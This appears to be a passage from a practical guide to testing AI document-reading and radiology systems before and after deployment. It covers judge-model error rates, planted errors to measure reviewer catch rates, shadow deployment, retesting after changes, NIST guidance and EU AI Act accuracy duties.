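Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading error rate when errors are rare. Suppose a model reads one amount from each of 100,000 documents and gets 100 wrong, and the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. It flags 90 real errors and 999 correct answers, which makes the error rate look about eleven times higher than it is. The judge still narrows the search, because a person can check the 1,089 flagged answers instead of all 100,000. Checking a random sample of the rest gives a rough limit on how many errors the judge missed.

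Many output fields don't need an AI judge. Ordinary software can compare an amount, a date or a fixed label with the right answer, so the judge and the experts only have to grade free text.

### Testing the reviewers too

The share of errors that people catch affects expected cost as much as the model's error rate does. Reader studies in radiology show that this share depends on the reader's expertise and on how persuasive the output is, so an organisation should measure it with its own staff, working with their normal software and workload.

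Natural errors are too rare to measure what share of them reviewers catch. To measure a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 90 errors, and Model A takes 90,000 documents to produce that many wrong amounts. The evaluator can instead plant errors in the output and count how many the reviewers correct. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes and include omissions, which are harder to notice. Before money is transferred or a doctor reads the report, a second check has to remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

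The measured rate at which clerks catch errors will probably be too high. If 100 of 2,000 documents contain a planted error, a clerk sees one about every 20 documents and has good reason to stay alert. In live work with Model A, a wrong amount would appear only once in 1,000 documents. Spreading the planted errors over several months of real work makes the estimate more realistic, but delays it.

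The test should also record how long the review takes and how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one. If clerks catch more errors only because they doubt every answer, the system may not save any time.

### Shadow deployment

Once the test results look acceptable, the organisation can run the system silently on live cases, as Northwestern did with its pneumothorax alerts. This shadow deployment exposes problems that a prepared test set leaves out, such as failed uploads, a new supplier's layout or a dirty camera lens.

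It can also make large samples practical, because staff still do the work in the usual way. Suppose the company compares Model A's amounts with those its clerks enter for 30,000 documents. If the clerks get 0.2% wrong and the model 0.1%, the clerks will make about 60 errors and the model about 30. An expert who doesn't know which answer came from the model then has to settle only about 90 disagreements. The comparison misses cases where the clerk and the model make the same mistake, so the expert should also check a random sample of the agreements.

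This shortcut works less well in radiology, where two reports can differ in many ways without either being wrong. A hospital could limit the comparison to a short list of severe findings.

Shadow deployment cannot show how reviewers respond to the output, because they don't see it. The organisation can find this out by starting live use with a small share of cases and having a second person check them independently.

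### Monitoring, and retesting after every change

After launch, someone should keep checking a random sample of the output, including cases nobody has questioned. These checks are slow to detect a change in the rate of rare errors. If the company audits 200 documents a week, it will find one of Model A's wrong amounts about every five weeks. If the error rate tripled, the company would find about three in the same period and could need months to be sure anything had changed.

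The company can get an earlier warning by tracking more common events, such as the share of unknowns, invoices that fail to add up, and corrections by clerks. Corrections could fall because the model has improved or because the clerks have stopped checking. To find out which, the company can plant errors and see whether the clerks catch them.

The system needs a new test after any change, whether the vendor updates the model or the organisation alters the prompt, the scanner or the image size. Microsoft's tagging system, for example, shrinks its pictures to 1,024 pixels. That may be fine for tagging large objects such as a sword, but it could blur a decimal point on a scanned page. If a vendor offers fixed versions of a model, the organisation can stay on the old one until it has tested the new one.

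Retesting needs less expert time than the first test. The organisation can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 cases and have experts review only those where the answers differ, perhaps 400. Where the answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the review gives the difference between their error counts across all 30,000 cases. It does not give either version's total, because experts do not see the cases where both give the same wrong answer. The test set also needs new cases from time to time, because staff who keep adjusting the prompt to pass the same test will eventually tailor it to those cases.

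### Whether the test is worth its cost

A thorough evaluation takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs two minutes to check an X-ray, checking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours, and many hospitals are using AI because they are short of radiologists. Targeted samples, automated comparison and reviewing only disagreements all reduce the work, but none removes the need for experts.

The value of the test depends on the volume of work and the harm an error can do. For the company with a million documents, choosing Model A over Model B saves $315,000 a year, so even a $50,000 test would pay for itself quickly. With 10,000 documents a year, the saving would be $3,150, and it would make more sense to check every amount by hand or to use the model only where errors do little harm.

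An organisation also cannot easily rely on results from elsewhere. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports a review of 30 studies of medical text summarisation, in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from elsewhere, and only one analysed the risk to patients. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, which also concerns text, reviewed 11 studies, of which two measured hallucination and none tested prospective clinical use.

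Public benchmarks are much cheaper, and a company choosing among 20 models can use them as a first filter. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, says that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective. The filter should exclude only models that do badly on a relevant test. If the company had kept only the model with the fewest total errors, it would have discarded Model A.

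### What NIST recommends

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers benchmarks. It recommends defining the evaluation's objectives before choosing a benchmark, then covers running the test and reporting the results. In their comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient as an objective, and that NIST should give reliability equal standing.

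The draft closest to the plan described here is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026). The framework helps an organisation design a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) process around its own goals, and it covers models that take images as well as text. Corporate Compliance Insights lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate", and warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. The framework is deliberately general, so the organisation still has to decide which errors count and how many cases to check.

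NIST has also begun testing models itself, on data that developers cannot see. According to its July announcement, the first three tasks use vision-language models to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that readers should not expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that testing on data that reflect the actual application is essential.

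In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of national bodies that evaluate AI, published international best-practice guidance. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results, so the organisation still has to work out both itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring and safety components of products and infrastructure as examples. A model that reads payslips for a loan decision might fall under the rules, as might one that reads pressure gauges as part of a power station's safety system. A model that only copies supplier invoices into a ledger probably would not.

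Article 15 requires developers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use them. The article sets no minimum score and names no metric, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

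These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them from August 2026. The National Law Review gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery

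Technical standards could make "appropriate" more precise, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. A developer that follows the published standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

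A reported accuracy figure may not help a buyer much. Model B's developer could truthfully report 13,000 errors per million documents, well below Model A's 21,000. The buyer would still have to ask how many of those errors were wrong amounts, and then measure how many its own clerks would catch.
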